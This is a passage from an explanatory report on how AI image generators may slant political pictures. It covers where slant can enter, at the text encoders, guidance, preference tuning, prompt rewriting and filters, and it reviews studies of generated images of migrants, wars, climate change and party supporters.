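The percentages may exaggerate the disagreement, because they depend on where zero falls. In OpenCLIP the scores ran from about +0.02 down to −0.15, and a slightly different pair of phrases could have moved many artworks across zero. The ranking of artworks within each encoder doesn't depend on zero, and it also differed between encoders. African masks ranked first and second for political engagement in SigLIP, while in OpenAI's CLIP a mask was among the four least engaged works. On another scale, Vermeer's *The Music Lesson* scored closer to domination in SigLIP and closer to harmony in the other two.

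So the same picture can have different political associations in different encoders. Boisnard couldn't isolate the reason, since the encoders differ in both their training data and their training method. "Politically engaged" doesn't distinguish left from right, and sorting paintings is a different task from generating photographs. It is reasonable to infer that two generators with different encoders would draw "illegal immigrants" differently, but this experiment didn't test that.

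Several newer generators, including Qwen-Image and SANA, use a language model as the encoder. This lets the developer put a system prompt, a standing instruction about how to interpret requests, before the user's prompt. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, examined how this instruction affects prompts such as "a botanist". When they removed it, the vectors became less strongly associated with one gender but stayed about as close in meaning to the original prompt. They also had the language model turn the vectors back into text. With the system prompt, this text often contained gendered words that the user hadn't typed. Such words were much rarer without it. The demographic traits in the text matched those in the finished pictures 64 percent of the time, but this figure is hard to judge without knowing how often they would match by chance.

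Park and colleagues also found that naming one trait in a prompt could narrow others in the images. The prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair, though it mentioned neither race nor hair color. A loaded term such as "illegal" might similarly narrow the age, sex and clothing of the people pictured, as well as suggesting a border.

Language models can represent party affiliation internally. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) describes a direction among one model's internal vectors that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one text of each kind, their positions along this direction correctly show which is which about 94.5 percent of the time. Strengthening or removing that component while the model was writing changed what it wrote. The experiment covered only text, but if an image generator used such a model as its encoder, a term's partisan associations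 might influence the picture even if no training caption had paired the term with a scene.

### Sampling

The sampler starts from random noise and the encoder's vectors, and produces the picture. In a diffusion model, the best-documented kind of generator, it works in small steps. At each step a network estimates which part of the current image is noise, and the sampler removes some of it. Pictures made this way often match the prompt only loosely. Most diffusion systems therefore use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans set out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). The network makes two estimates at each step, and the sampler combines them:

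e = e_u + w(e_c − e_u)

Here e_c is the noise estimate given the prompt (c for "conditional"), and e_u is the estimate given an empty prompt (u for "unconditional"). The guidance weight w multiplies their difference, which is the prompt's contribution, and e is the combined estimate that the sampler uses. With a weight of 0 the prompt has no influence, and with a weight of 1 the formula gives e_c. Larger weights push e past e_c. If e_u is 0.2 and e_c is 0.5 at some point in the image, a weight of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, well beyond either estimate.

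Overshooting favours pictures that unmistakably fit the prompt. According to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), it approximately sharpens the distribution of possible pictures, so the dominant kinds become more common and the rarer kinds disappear. Suppose that without guidance, 60 percent of the pictures for "illegal immigrants" would show a crowd at a fence and 40 percent a family at a counter. In a simple version of sharpening, a guidance weight of 3 raises both shares to the power 3, giving 0.216 and 0.064. Rescaled to add up to 100 percent, these become about 77 and 23 percent. A weight of 7.5 would give about 95 and 5 percent.

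In this example, guidance amplifies the more common imagery, whichever side it resembles. If "undocumented migrants" started with 40 percent fences and 60 percent counters, it would end with about 23 and 77 percent. The gap between the two phrases' shares of fence pictures would grow from 20 percentage points to 54. Guidance could therefore turn a slight difference between phrases in the training data, or a slight slant toward one side, into an obvious one.

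The calculation assumes that fences and counters are equally common in the training pictures overall. When they aren't, the formula can favour a minority scene, because it subtracts what the model would draw without a prompt. Suppose a crowd at a fence has a 40 percent share and people on an ordinary street have 60 percent, but street scenes are three times as common as fences overall. Relative to how common each scene is, the phrase is then twice as strongly associated with the fence. Guidance multiplies each scene's overall frequency by the cube of that association, which gives 1 × 2³ = 8 for the fence and 3 × 1³ = 3 for the street, so the fence's share rises from 40 percent to about 73 percent. Guidance therefore favours the scene most distinctive of a phrase, which for a loaded term may well be the cliché that campaigners use.

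Real samplers follow this arithmetic only roughly. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) calls it a popular misconception that guided sampling draws from such a reweighted distribution, and cites several theoretical papers against this view. The 77 percent illustrates the direction of the effect, but a real system's figure could differ.

Experiments support the claim that guidance reduces variety. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), raising the guidance weight from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced the variety of pictures on two measures. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) used a small model and artificial two-dimensional data, which make it easy to see what happens to each sample. Guidance eliminated the outliers but crowded the samples into the centre of the data.

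*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes the loss of variety to early guidance, which shifts samples towards the average and suppresses weaker alternatives, and to late guidance, which shrinks the differences between pictures of the same kind. The early period probably matters more for framing. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* notes that the model's first prediction already contains the overall layout, main colours and object placement, so the model may favour a crowd over a family at a counter within the first few steps. *Stage-wise Dynamics* recommends weaker guidance at the start and end and stronger guidance in the middle, which preserves more variety.

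These papers deal with image quality and variety in general and don't test political prompts. But Ho and Salimans warned in 2022 that losing variety could do harm in deployed systems when parts of the data are underrepresented.

Companies rarely disclose how their commercial generators sample. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, explains safety checks in detail but doesn't give a sampling method or guidance weight. Some commercial generators may not use diffusion. A model can instead build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Such a model could also favour typical pictures, but the formula above wouldn't necessarily describe how.

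### Tuning on human preferences

After training an image generator, developers often show people two pictures made from the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the generator towards pictures that the second model scores higher. Given the same prompts, the adjusted generator makes some kinds of picture more often than before.

The people choosing can introduce slant without political motives. They may prefer the fence to the counter because it has dramatic light and a strong composition. If they choose it two times out of three, a standard version of the method doubles the odds of a fence picture, so a 60–40 split in favor of the fence becomes 75–25. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model makes the change smaller. Or they may prefer smiling faces and clean clothes, which would make migration look more comfortable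 than it is. Their instructions could also introduce slant, for example if a company tells them to mark down pictures that look threatening.

This account is an inference from how the method works. The nearest evidence concerns other kinds of later training. *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. It requested pictures of 100 random objects from each model and checked for additions (such as a tree behind a requested apple), omissions and recurring objects. Models adapted to a particular artistic style showed more bias than general-purpose ones, which became less biased over the period. This suggests that later training can change what a generator adds to a prompt. But style training uses example pictures instead of people's choices, and the study had no political prompts.

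### Prompt rewriting

OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for developers explains that a chat model automatically revises the user's prompt "for improved performance" and returns the new text in a separate field. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, customers who use DALL-E 3 through Azure, the company's cloud service, can't disable or customise this step. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a newer variant, a thinking mode that can reason about a basic prompt and search the web before drawing. For a subject in the news, that search could lead the model to draw on that week's press images.

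In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They used 280 everyday situations, each without a location and in 31 combinations of language and place. The rewriters sometimes added plausible details that the original prompt hadn't asked for. For "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL-E 3's rewriter added the Sydney Opera House and a koala in a eucalyptus tree. GPT-Image-1.5's rewriter put "a lawyer in Finland" on a street of snow-dusted buildings, and Imagen 4's rewriter turned "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset.

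The additions were also repetitive. For prompts set in Switzerland and the Nordic countries, 77 to 96 percent of the rewritten versions contained at least one of ten distinctive words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet". For Finland, winter imagery appeared even in prompts about politics and advertising.

Urman and colleagues then tested whether the rewriting caused stereotypes in the pictures or merely coincided with them. They took prompts about Australia, Britain, India and the United States and ran both the originals and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions on two image models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev. "Outback" and "kangaroo" were distinctive of Australian pictures, and "cobblestone" and "pub" of British ones, only when the models were given the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the models produced bindis and dhotis from the original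 prompts too, while the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

This is strong evidence that rewriting can put a stereotype into a picture, but the main experiment covers one rewriter and four English-speaking contexts, and the stereotypes studied are all cultural. A rewriter that adds a koala to a prompt about an Australian politician might well add a fence and guards to one about "illegal immigrants". It might also replace the phrase with "people at a border crossing" and keep the term's slant out of the picture.

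Developers can deliberately use prompt rewriting to carry out a policy. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes instructions that Derek Leben extracted from GPT-4 in December 2023. They required image descriptions to specify each person's gender and ancestry, with equal probability for different ancestries. The rule was gone by the following month. A rule like this would change which people appear at the fence but keep the fence itself, so it could remove one stereotype from the picture without changing how the picture frames the issue.

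*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) offers the best indication of how a rewriter might treat a loaded term. The study gave ten language models pairs of questions with the same subject but different vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The questions covered ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. All ten models' answers moved towards the side whose terms the question used, by 0.74 points on average on a five-point scale, an effect the paper calls ideological mimicry.

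A shift of that size can leave a model on the same side of the issue. The terms reversed the side that the answer supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for three closed ones. Reversals were less common when the models wrote freely, at 9.8 and 1.2 percent, than when they chose from a scale. Free writing is closer to what a rewriter does, so the lower figures are probably the better guide. The effect averaged 1.10 points for Gaza and 1.01 for gun control, but 0.28 for immigration, the smallest of any topic.

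If rewriters respond to terms in the same way, they would produce an echo, probably a worse one for "gun control" than for "illegal immigrants". This is still a conjecture about pictures, because a model that answers a policy question more favourably doesn't necessarily describe a more favourable scene, and a short instruction to describe people plainly might suppress the effect.

The effect may also be politically uneven. Compared with ordinary survey questions, terms and premises from the generally more liberal side moved the answers about three times as far as those from the conservative side. A rewriter with the same imbalance would echo both sides' wording, but the liberal side's more strongly. The answers also moved towards a user's ideology when the researchers stated it. A chat product that remembers users' politics could therefore rewrite the same prompt differently for two people,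 neither of whom would see the other's picture.

### Filters before and after generation

A filter allows or blocks a prompt or a finished picture. OpenAI filters both in ChatGPT Images 2.5. A language model checks the request against company policy before generation, and a separate safety model checks the inputs to the image model and the finished picture. OpenAI's tests of these safeguards include a "political" category. They measure whether prohibited pictures reach the user but don't compare left-wing with right-wing requests.

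Filters can create slant by removing more of one kind of picture than another. Suppose the generator makes 60 fence pictures and 40 counter pictures, and a violence filter removes half of the fence pictures because they contain weapons or injured people. Users then receive 30 fence pictures and 40 counter pictures, so the fence's share falls from 60 percent to about 43 percent. The filter has no rule about immigration, but it has made the counter the more common picture. A filter could also block one side's terms more often than the other's, perhaps because a term appears on a list of slurs.

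Rewriting a prompt can also filter it. Microsoft says its rewriting step steers DALL-E 3 away from public figures and harmful content, so a user can receive a milder picture without seeing a refusal. Urman and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 refused political prompts about China far more often than those about English-speaking countries. That difference does not show whether filters treat political sides within a country unevenly.

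### Locating the slant in one step

An audit of only the finished pictures can detect slant but can't show which step introduced it. To find out, a tester has to change one step at a time and test both sides' terms with each change.

| Step | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Captioned pictures | The political terms in the training captions | The pictures and the training procedure |
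| Text encoder | The encoder, or its system prompt | The training pairs and the user's prompt |
| Sampling | The guidance weight | The model, the encoded prompt and the starting noise |
| Preference tuning | The model's version, before or after tuning | The prompt, the starting noise and the guidance weight |
| Prompt rewriting | The original or rewritten prompt | An image model with no rewriting step |
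| Filters | Whether the tester counts pictures before or after filtering | Everything else |

Changing captions or encoders usually means retraining a model, which is expensive, though researchers can do it with small models. Removing a system prompt or changing the guidance weight takes minutes with a model that anyone can download. Normally, only the company that makes a commercial generator can compare it before and after tuning, or inspect the pictures its filters block. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues similarly recommend comparing successive versions of a language model, because they couldn't tell from their own experiment which stage of training produced the mimicry.

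Outsiders can study prompt rewriting more easily than the other possible causes. They could repeat the experiment by Urman and colleagues with loaded terms, and they could also test a current product. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, developers can send a prompt to the ChatGPT Images 2.5 models directly or through a chat model. If the echo appeared only when prompts went through the chat model, rewriting would be the likely cause, unless OpenAI also processes direct prompts in ways it doesn't document.

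Even clean tests can give results that don't add up, because the steps interact. Suppose training leaves an even split between fences and counters, rewriting moves it to 60–40 in favor of fences, and a guidance weight of 3 moves it to 77–23, which puts fences 27 points above an even split. Turning off the rewriting removes all 27 points, since guidance then has no majority to amplify. Setting the weight to 1 while leaving the rewriting on removes 17. The two effects add up to 44 points, more than the whole slant, so a tester also needs to try the changes in combination.

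## What generators draw when asked for contested subjects

Studies of generated pictures can show what slant looks like, even if they can't identify its cause. Researchers have counted the people in pictures of migration, noted how close the viewer seems to stand, and listed the flags in pictures of war. Most of these studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The most recent test includes image models that OpenAI and Google released in 2026, but it covers social stereotypes, not party politics.

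### Number and density of people

The most detailed count is in Hart's *Using Generative AI to Investigate the Multimodal Representation of Refugees and Migrants* (2025). On 13 February 2025, Hart, a linguist at Lancaster University, made 144 pictures with Magic Media, a tool on the design website Canva that runs on Stable Diffusion. Each prompt joined "refugees" or "migrants" to one of the six verbs of motion that most often accompanied those nouns in an archive of television news: arrive, cross, enter, flee, flood or pour. Hart requested photographs in square, landscape and portrait format for each prompt, and the tool returned four pictures per request.

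Twenty or more people appeared in 68.8 percent of the pictures. Hart also recorded whether the people looked separate or merged into a single mass, and whether the group ended inside the frame. Both nouns mostly produced large groups, but the people merged into a mass in 59.7 percent of the pictures for "migrants" and 43.1 percent for "refugees." In 63.2 percent of the pictures overall, the group ran past the edge of the frame or off to the horizon. Large, merged crowds with no visible end were the most common type, with 61 of the 144 pictures. Small groups of separate people, all inside the frame, came next with 34.

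The verb "flood" had the most striking effect. Of the 24 pictures generated with it, 18 showed a sprawling mass of people. Some mixed the people with water, and others put a crowd where the water would be. The generator had illustrated a metaphor that many speakers use without picturing water. Hart notes that these pictures were less realistic than the rest and less faithful to real news images.

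The prompts behind the 68.8 percent used plural nouns, which call for more than one person, and a third of the pictures came from prompts with "flood" or "pour", which already suggest great numbers. The figure therefore doesn't measure what a generator draws for "immigration". Hart expects singular nouns to produce different and perhaps more favourable pictures.

The comparison between "migrants" and "refugees" is better evidence about the effect of a word, because both nouns appeared with the same six verbs. Still, the difference is only 12 pictures (43 against 31, out of 72 each), which barely passes the usual test of statistical significance. That test assumes that the pictures are independent of each other, but four pictures from one request may be similar. Distance could also explain part of the difference, since people far from the camera blur together and "migrants" produced more distant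 views.

Hart treats the pictures as a guide to what the internet associates with these words. That inference is less reliable than the counts, because guidance during sampling can exaggerate the most common or distinctive imagery.

### Setting

In 79.2 percent of Hart's pictures, the setting was somewhere along people's journey, most often a road, track, field, mountain path or desert. Only 11 pictures showed people settled in a new country, and three showed the circumstances they had left. A typical picture therefore didn't show why these people moved or how things turned out for them.

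The sea appeared only in pictures generated from prompts with "migrants". There were 11 of these, six of them from "migrants arrive". Among pictures of people travelling by vehicle, 8 of 11 for "migrants" showed boats, while 5 of 6 for "refugees" showed buses. Prompts with "refugees" also produced more camps, borders and processing centres. Hart connects the boats with European news about crossings to Italy, Greece and Britain. The numbers are small, but the difference is hard to explain by what the words mean, since refugees cross the sea too.

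Fences, police or soldiers appeared in only nine of the 144 pictures. Large crowds were common, but few had a fence or a guard in view. Pictures of a crowd pressed against a border fence were therefore uncommon, though that seems an obvious guess at what a generator would draw.

The setting also varies with the tool and the prompt. Researchers used Leonardo.ai to generate images of the border between Mexico and the United States, according to TecScience, a science news site of Mexico's Tecnológico de Monterrey. For "migration", the tool produced male farmworkers in hats carrying luggage through a desert, some on horseback as if in the nineteenth century. For "wall", it produced an endless perforated metal structure in an empty landscape. Supporters and opponents of the wall might both accept that picture as accurate, although it leaves out the people who want to cross and those who live nearby.

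Image generators often set pictures of war in a ruined city. *Memory of the multitude and representation in AI-generated images of war* (Laba, Roman and Parmelee, 2025) examines 200 pictures of the Russia–Ukraine war collected on 29 August 2024 from Midjourney 6.1, Adobe Firefly Image 3 and Stable Diffusion. Of the 23 prompts, seven were neutral, seven took a Russian perspective, seven took a Ukrainian one, and two asked for invented products such as a film poster. Scenes of destruction made up 35.5 percent of the pictures and active combat 10.5 percent. Nearly all the destruction was in towns and cities, though the war has also devastated the countryside.

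In a study of press photographs cited by Laba and colleagues, rubble formed the backdrop in 42 percent of the *Guardian*'s pictures of the war and 33 percent of the *New York Times*'s, but in 14 percent of a Ukrainian outlet's and 2 percent of a Russian outlet's. The generators' share of ruins was close to that of the Western newspapers and far from that of the Russian outlet, though the comparison is rough because the two studies defined their categories differently. A supporter of the Russian government could reasonably call this a slant, but it would not be associated with any party in American or British politics, because the press in both countries illustrates the war this way.

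Pictures of climate change frame the issue largely through the causes and remedies they show. For *Myth-making machines*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Darge (2025) coded 960 pictures from GPT-4o, Ideogram and Imagen for recurring visual elements and found six "myths", stories that make a debatable view seem natural. These myths largely fitted ecological modernisation, the view that cleaner technology and reform within the existing economy can deal with environmental damage. In a further test of rival accounts, only GPT-4o could produce pictures that strongly challenged this mainstream view.

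"Left" and "right" don't describe this slant well. A voter who opposes climate policy and an activist who wants the economy to shrink would both find their views missing. Darge thinks the mainstream approach is insufficient, while somebody who thinks it is sensible might call the same pictures realistic.

For *How Does GenAI "See" Climate Change*, O'Neill, White and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of tools for newsroom use: ChatGPT, Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, Microsoft Copilot and Getty Images' generator. They covered seven news topics, including heatwaves, net zero and migration, using simple, detailed and "story"-style prompts. They concluded that there were substantial barriers to making meaningful pictures for climate stories. An editor could reject a generated picture as a cliché without detecting any politics in it.

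### Viewpoint

The direction of travel was clear in 119 of Hart's pictures. People came towards the viewer in 69.8 percent of these, moved across the view in 19.3 percent and walked away in 10.9 percent. About half of all the pictures showed the scene from eye level, and 41 percent showed it from above at an angle. Medium distance was the most common, at 52.8 percent.

Hart argues that a large crowd approaching at eye level looks like an impending threat, while a small family seen from the same position invites sympathy. If that is right, a tester judging slant has to consider camera angle and group size together. Showing people approaching is also not necessarily hostile, because a photographer who wants faces in the picture usually has to stand in front of people.

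Images of "refugees" also included more close-ups, while images of "migrants" included more distant views. Hart's two coders agreed least about distance, with a score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement, against an average of 0.85 for all features. The difference is probably real, but it depends on a judgement that trained coders found difficult.

The pictures by Laba and colleagues also showed Zelensky and Putin at different distances. Zelensky often appeared in close-up, while Putin appeared mainly in medium shots, which suggest an acquaintance rather than a friend. Both men usually looked straight at the viewer. Laba and colleagues suggest that the closer view could make viewers feel warmer towards Zelensky. However, only 20 pictures showed leaders, and the generators may have reproduced the way photographers usually portray each man.

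### Who appears in the picture

In *Pixels of Prejudice*, Elhosary (2025) examined 1,200 pictures that DALL-E 3 produced in August 2024, four for each of 300 prompts. The prompts covered seven news topics: poverty, migration, social movements, global health, economic instability, terrorism and the war in Gaza. Thirty-five prompts were neutral, such as "refugee" or "protestor", and 35 were framed, such as "refugees fleeing in a small boat".

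The other 230 were counter-prompts, which Elhosary wrote after seeing the first results, mostly to test whether different wording would remove a stereotype. After "poor person" produced distressed Black men, for example, Elhosary tried "poor Western person", "poor resilient Western person", "poor woman" and several other versions. Counter-prompts made up more than three quarters of the total, so the study's overall percentages mix what DALL-E 3 drew by default with the results of attempts to change it. Readers can't use them to estimate what share of ordinary requests would produce a given stereotype.

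The four pictures from each prompt were also nearly identical, with the same kind of person in the same composition. The 1,200 pictures are therefore closer to 300 independent observations, so Elhosary's significance tests overstate the certainty of the results. Elhosary attributes the repetition to the training data. DALL-E 3's prompt rewriting is another possible cause, because a rewriter that always adds the same details would make the pictures alike.

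With those limits, the pictures showed some groups far more often than others. When prompts didn't specify gender, 74.6 percent of the figures were men. Children appeared only when a prompt asked for them. When migration prompts didn't specify ethnicity, 56 pictures showed people whom the coders classed as Arab or Middle Eastern, 24 showed Westerners and 8 showed Black people. Elhosary didn't compare these shares with the real refugee population, so we can't tell from them how far the pictures differ from it.

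For the prompt "Syrian refugee crisis", DALL-E 3 drew an unkempt man holding his child in a dusty place. For "Ukrainian refugee crisis", it drew a mother in a clean, orderly scene with few signs of suffering. Elhosary interprets this as greater sympathy for Western refugees. Part of the difference has a factual basis, since Ukraine barred most men of military age from leaving and many of its refugees were women with children. The clean surroundings are harder to explain that way. It's also unclear which picture would make viewers more sympathetic, because they might well feel more pity for the father.

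Women often had secondary roles in the images, even when the prompt was about them. When Elhosary asked for "refugee women fleeing in a small boat", the women sat still while men rowed. In pictures of protests, men led the march and women stood behind them with signs. These gender stereotypes could appear in images of both a pro-life march and a pro-choice rally.

*Hidden Bias in the Machine*, the 2025 study of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, gives a clearer sign that image generators depict Democrats and Republicans differently. Its prompts included "a photo of a democratic person" and "a photo of a republican person". People labelled the resulting pictures by apparent race, gender, age and build.

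| Share of people who looked | Stable Diffusion 1.5, "democratic" | Stable Diffusion 1.5, "republican" | Flux-1, "democratic" | Flux-1, "republican" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Male | 66% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Senior | 74% | 74% | 10% | 100% |
| Overweight | 0% | 26% | 40% | 100% |

Flux-1 depicted all republicans as old, overweight white men. Republican voters in the United States are on average older and whiter than Democratic ones, so the images exaggerate a real difference in an unflattering way. Flux-1 also misrepresented Democrats by showing only white men. The lower-case adjectives in the prompts may also have affected the results, because "a republican person" can mean an opponent of monarchy. Both models are old, and the study offers no evidence about current ones.

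Image generators can also leave out the people responsible for an event. For *Visualizing conflict*, Theodosiou, Papa and Markou (2026) gave DALL-E 3 and DeepAI the captions of 28 news photographs of the Israel–Hamas war from the *Guardian* and Al Jazeera. After 178 journalism students in Cyprus had rated the generated pictures for realism, aesthetics and impact, the researchers analysed the ten highest-rated from each tool. All of these showed civilians, mostly people whose clothes suggested they were Palestinian. Neither Israeli forces nor Hamas appeared, although the fires and ruins they had caused did.

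Theodosiou and colleagues argue that this turns a war into a humanitarian disaster with nobody to blame. One side could object that the pictures don't show who dropped the bombs, and the other that they leave out the attack of 7 October 2023. Fighters may be missing partly because of the captions and the selection, since students may have preferred touching pictures of civilians. DALL-E 3 could draw both parties when prompts named them. In Elhosary's test of August 2024, it produced masked Hamas fighters and Israeli soldiers with advanced weapons.

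### Emotion and agency

Elhosary classified each picture's frame as positive, neutral or negative. In positive frames, people looked strong, hopeful or resilient, and in negative frames they looked helpless, vulnerable or like victims. Of the coded pictures, 55 percent had negative frames, 25 percent had positive frames and 20 percent had neutral frames.

| Topic | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
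|---|---|---|---|
| Social movements | 191 | 4 | 29 |
| Global health | 76 | 46 | 14 |
| Economic instability | 5 | 16 | 131 |
| Migration and refugees | 0 | 72 | 103 |
| Poverty | 0 | 51 | 113 |
| Gaza war | 0 | 15 | 89 |
| Terrorism | 0 | 12 | 117 |

Most of the protest pictures were flattering, but none of the refugee pictures were. People were active in 224 of the protest pictures and passive in 16, while refugees were active in 5 and passive in 149. A different choice of topics would have changed the 55 percent, perhaps a great deal, because terrorism and poverty are grim subjects even when depicted fairly.

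A negative frame in this scheme can still be sympathetic. A helpless refugee is familiar victim imagery, which opponents of immigration might call slanted in favour of refugees. Hart's endless crowds are closer to threat imagery. The two studies therefore found opposite tendencies on the same issue, but they used different generators and different kinds of prompts. Hart used plural nouns with verbs of motion, while Elhosary told DALL-E 3 to draw individuals and not abstract scenes. Neither study can show which way generators slant "immigration" by default.

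A smaller study of a newer model also found stock imagery. In September 2025, Martins-Rodal and López Bolás (2026, *From search to imaginary*) asked Google's Gemini to illustrate ten questions about refugees that people in Spain often search for. They report that the pictures relied on established imagery of refugees. The study shows that a later model still produced stock imagery, but ten pictures are too few to establish how common it is.

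The flattering protest pictures don't clearly favour a party. Elhosary's neutral prompts for this topic, such as "activist" and "strike", mostly named no cause, so the pictures could benefit opponents of abortion and opponents of abortion bans equally. A government facing a protest might still object to them. Elhosary also found that protests outside the West looked slightly more tense.

The typical person in the pictures of the Ukraine war was a stoic soldier. Soldiers appeared in 103 of the 156 pictures that contained people, and most were adult, male and conventionally attractive. The tone was sombre in 87 of the 200 pictures, tense in 28 and peaceful in 12, and the rest had no definite tone. Laba and colleagues call the result sanitised because the pictures left out blood, wounds and death and had little focus on children and refugees.

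The press often leaves out wounded and dead people too. Laba and colleagues cite research that found them in only 1 to 2 percent of the war pictures on Russian and Ukrainian news sites. Graphic images were far more common in British newspapers' coverage of the 2006 conflict between Israel and Lebanon, where they made up 23 to 30 percent of the photographs. Generators may leave out casualties because of safety filters, press conventions or both, and we can't tell which from the pictures alone.

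### Symbols

The Ukrainian flag appeared in 28 of the 200 war pictures and the Russian flag in four. Ukrainian flags even appeared in four pictures that the researchers had requested from a Russian perspective.

The prompts in this study come close to testing both sides' terms. One Russian-perspective prompt referred to "Russia's special military operation in Ukraine", the Kremlin's phrase, and a Ukrainian one to "Russia's invasion of Ukraine". Across the set, images from Russian-perspective prompts showed less destruction and more resilience or neutrality, while those from Ukrainian-perspective prompts showed more ruins and more suffering civilians. These differences are an echo, because the pictures followed the side that the prompt took. The surplus of Ukrainian flags didn't reverse when the prompt changed sides, so it looks like a tilt.

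Firefly's refusals probably enlarged the surplus of Ukrainian flags. It supplied 18 of the 28, but it had declined most of the Russian-perspective prompts and nearly all of the neutral ones, so it had few opportunities to draw a Russian flag. Without Firefly, the count is ten Ukrainian flags to no more than four Russian ones, a much smaller gap. The echo also varied by generator. For a prompt about the resilience of the Russian people, Firefly produced peaceful civilian scenes, while Midjourney produced ruins.

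Clothing can also work as a symbol. DALL-E 3 often put Arab men in red-and-white keffiyehs and women refugees in hijabs. When Elhosary asked for Western terrorists, the men looked Western and less threatening, but some still wore a black-and-white keffiyeh. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* reports a similar association between terrorism and Middle Eastern appearance. Its tables show that 98 percent of the "terrorists" from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 67 percent of those from Flux-1 looked Middle Eastern, although its text gives a figure of over 90 percent for both.

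These associations can affect pictures of contested issues such as security and immigration. They harm the people they misrepresent, whatever the viewer's politics. Whether they help a party depends on how a campaign uses them.

### What a more specific prompt can fix

Elhosary's counter-prompts show how much a determined user could change in 2024. Adding details worked best. The prompt "businessman" produced a young Western man in an office, and "African middle-aged businessman" easily corrected that. Adding "in casual attire" helped remove traditional dress from a picture of Middle Eastern shoppers.

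Adding "ensuring diversity and inclusion" to the prompt varied the people in a food queue. But in a picture of evacuees after a bombing in a rural area, the same instruction put two Western-looking people in a group of Africans. Positive adjectives also changed people's appearance as well as the mood. A poor family in a food queue had dark skin and torn clothes, but when Elhosary added "hopeful", the family became well-groomed, with lighter skin and blue eyes. "Resilient" and "determined" usually produced more believable people than "happy", which led to exaggerated smiles.

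Some details persisted through repeated prompting. Removing the keffiyeh from Arab protesters took several attempts. Elhosary never obtained a picture of hostages without a gun, and in the best result the gun pointed downwards. Some stereotypes took four or five prompts to remove, and the replacement pictures often introduced subtler ones.

The study didn't systematically compare pictures from before and after a counter-prompt, so it wasn't designed to measure how often each technique works. The examples also depend on a user who notices the problem and has a better picture in mind. A pupil who asks for "refugee crisis" and gets a plausible picture has no reason to try again.

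### Photos, storyboards and comics

Nearly all of these studies looked at single pictures in a photographic style. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared photos with storyboards and four-panel comics. It tested four commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2, and Google's Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro) and two open models (FLUX.1-Dev and SDXL).

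The 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, each described two people without specifying which of them had some trait or caused some outcome. One described a truck driver and an optometrist, one of whom was incompetent. Annotators marked each picture as stereotyped if it showed the person suggested by the stereotype in that role, counter-stereotyped if it showed the other person in it, and neutral if it didn't show which person had the role.

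On average, the commercial models produced stereotyped results in 25.9 percent of photos. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics, at about 44 percent. With English prompts, Nano Banana 2 produced stereotyped results in 17.4 percent of photos and 44.9 percent of comics. The share was on average 7.2 points higher with Korean prompts than with English ones.

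With English prompts, 67.7 percent of GPT-Image-2's photos were neutral, 17.7 percent were stereotyped, and 14.5 percent went against the stereotype. Of its comics, only 16.4 percent were neutral, 40.3 percent were stereotyped, and about 43 percent went against the stereotype. A comic has to tell a story, and it is hard to tell this one without deciding who failed. The researchers conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypes, but their figures support a slightly different reading, because pictures that went against the stereotype also became much more common and slightly outnumbered the stereotyped ones.

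The average is still a problem for users who want a neutral comic, because a picture that overturns a stereotype also takes a position. The comics also included reasons for what people did. The optometrist who failed to help had a busy schedule, while the truck driver who failed looked confused or incompetent. Some comics included a moral, such as an unfriendly Christian reconciling with a Buddhist neighbour.

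The signs in photos were subtler, such as dyed hair to indicate mental illness. Similar effects appeared in 24 test videos from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo. In one, Veo added canned laughter after the truck driver failed.

Park, Min and colleagues left out political orientation, so their percentages don't directly measure how generators depict Democrats, Republicans or the two sides of the abortion debate. The same pressure to decide probably applies to these subjects, though. A photo of two people with opposing views on abortion can leave open who is right, but a four-panel comic has to give them lines, a quarrel and an ending, each of which can favour one side.

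FLUX.1-Dev and SDXL scored close to zero for stereotypes in every format, and 93.6 percent of their results were neutral. This was mainly because they failed to draw what the prompts described. They sometimes returned Japanese-style images or unrelated pictures of food.

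## Whether the framing of a picture changes political opinions

Hart found large crowds in most pictures of migrants and refugees. These crowds matter more if they change how viewers think about migration. Experiments suggest that they can, but the shifts are small and often limited to some viewers, and text beside the picture can override the picture's effect. Most of this evidence comes from news photographs. Researchers have started testing generated pictures, but few of their experiments measure political opinions.

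### Experiments with generated pictures

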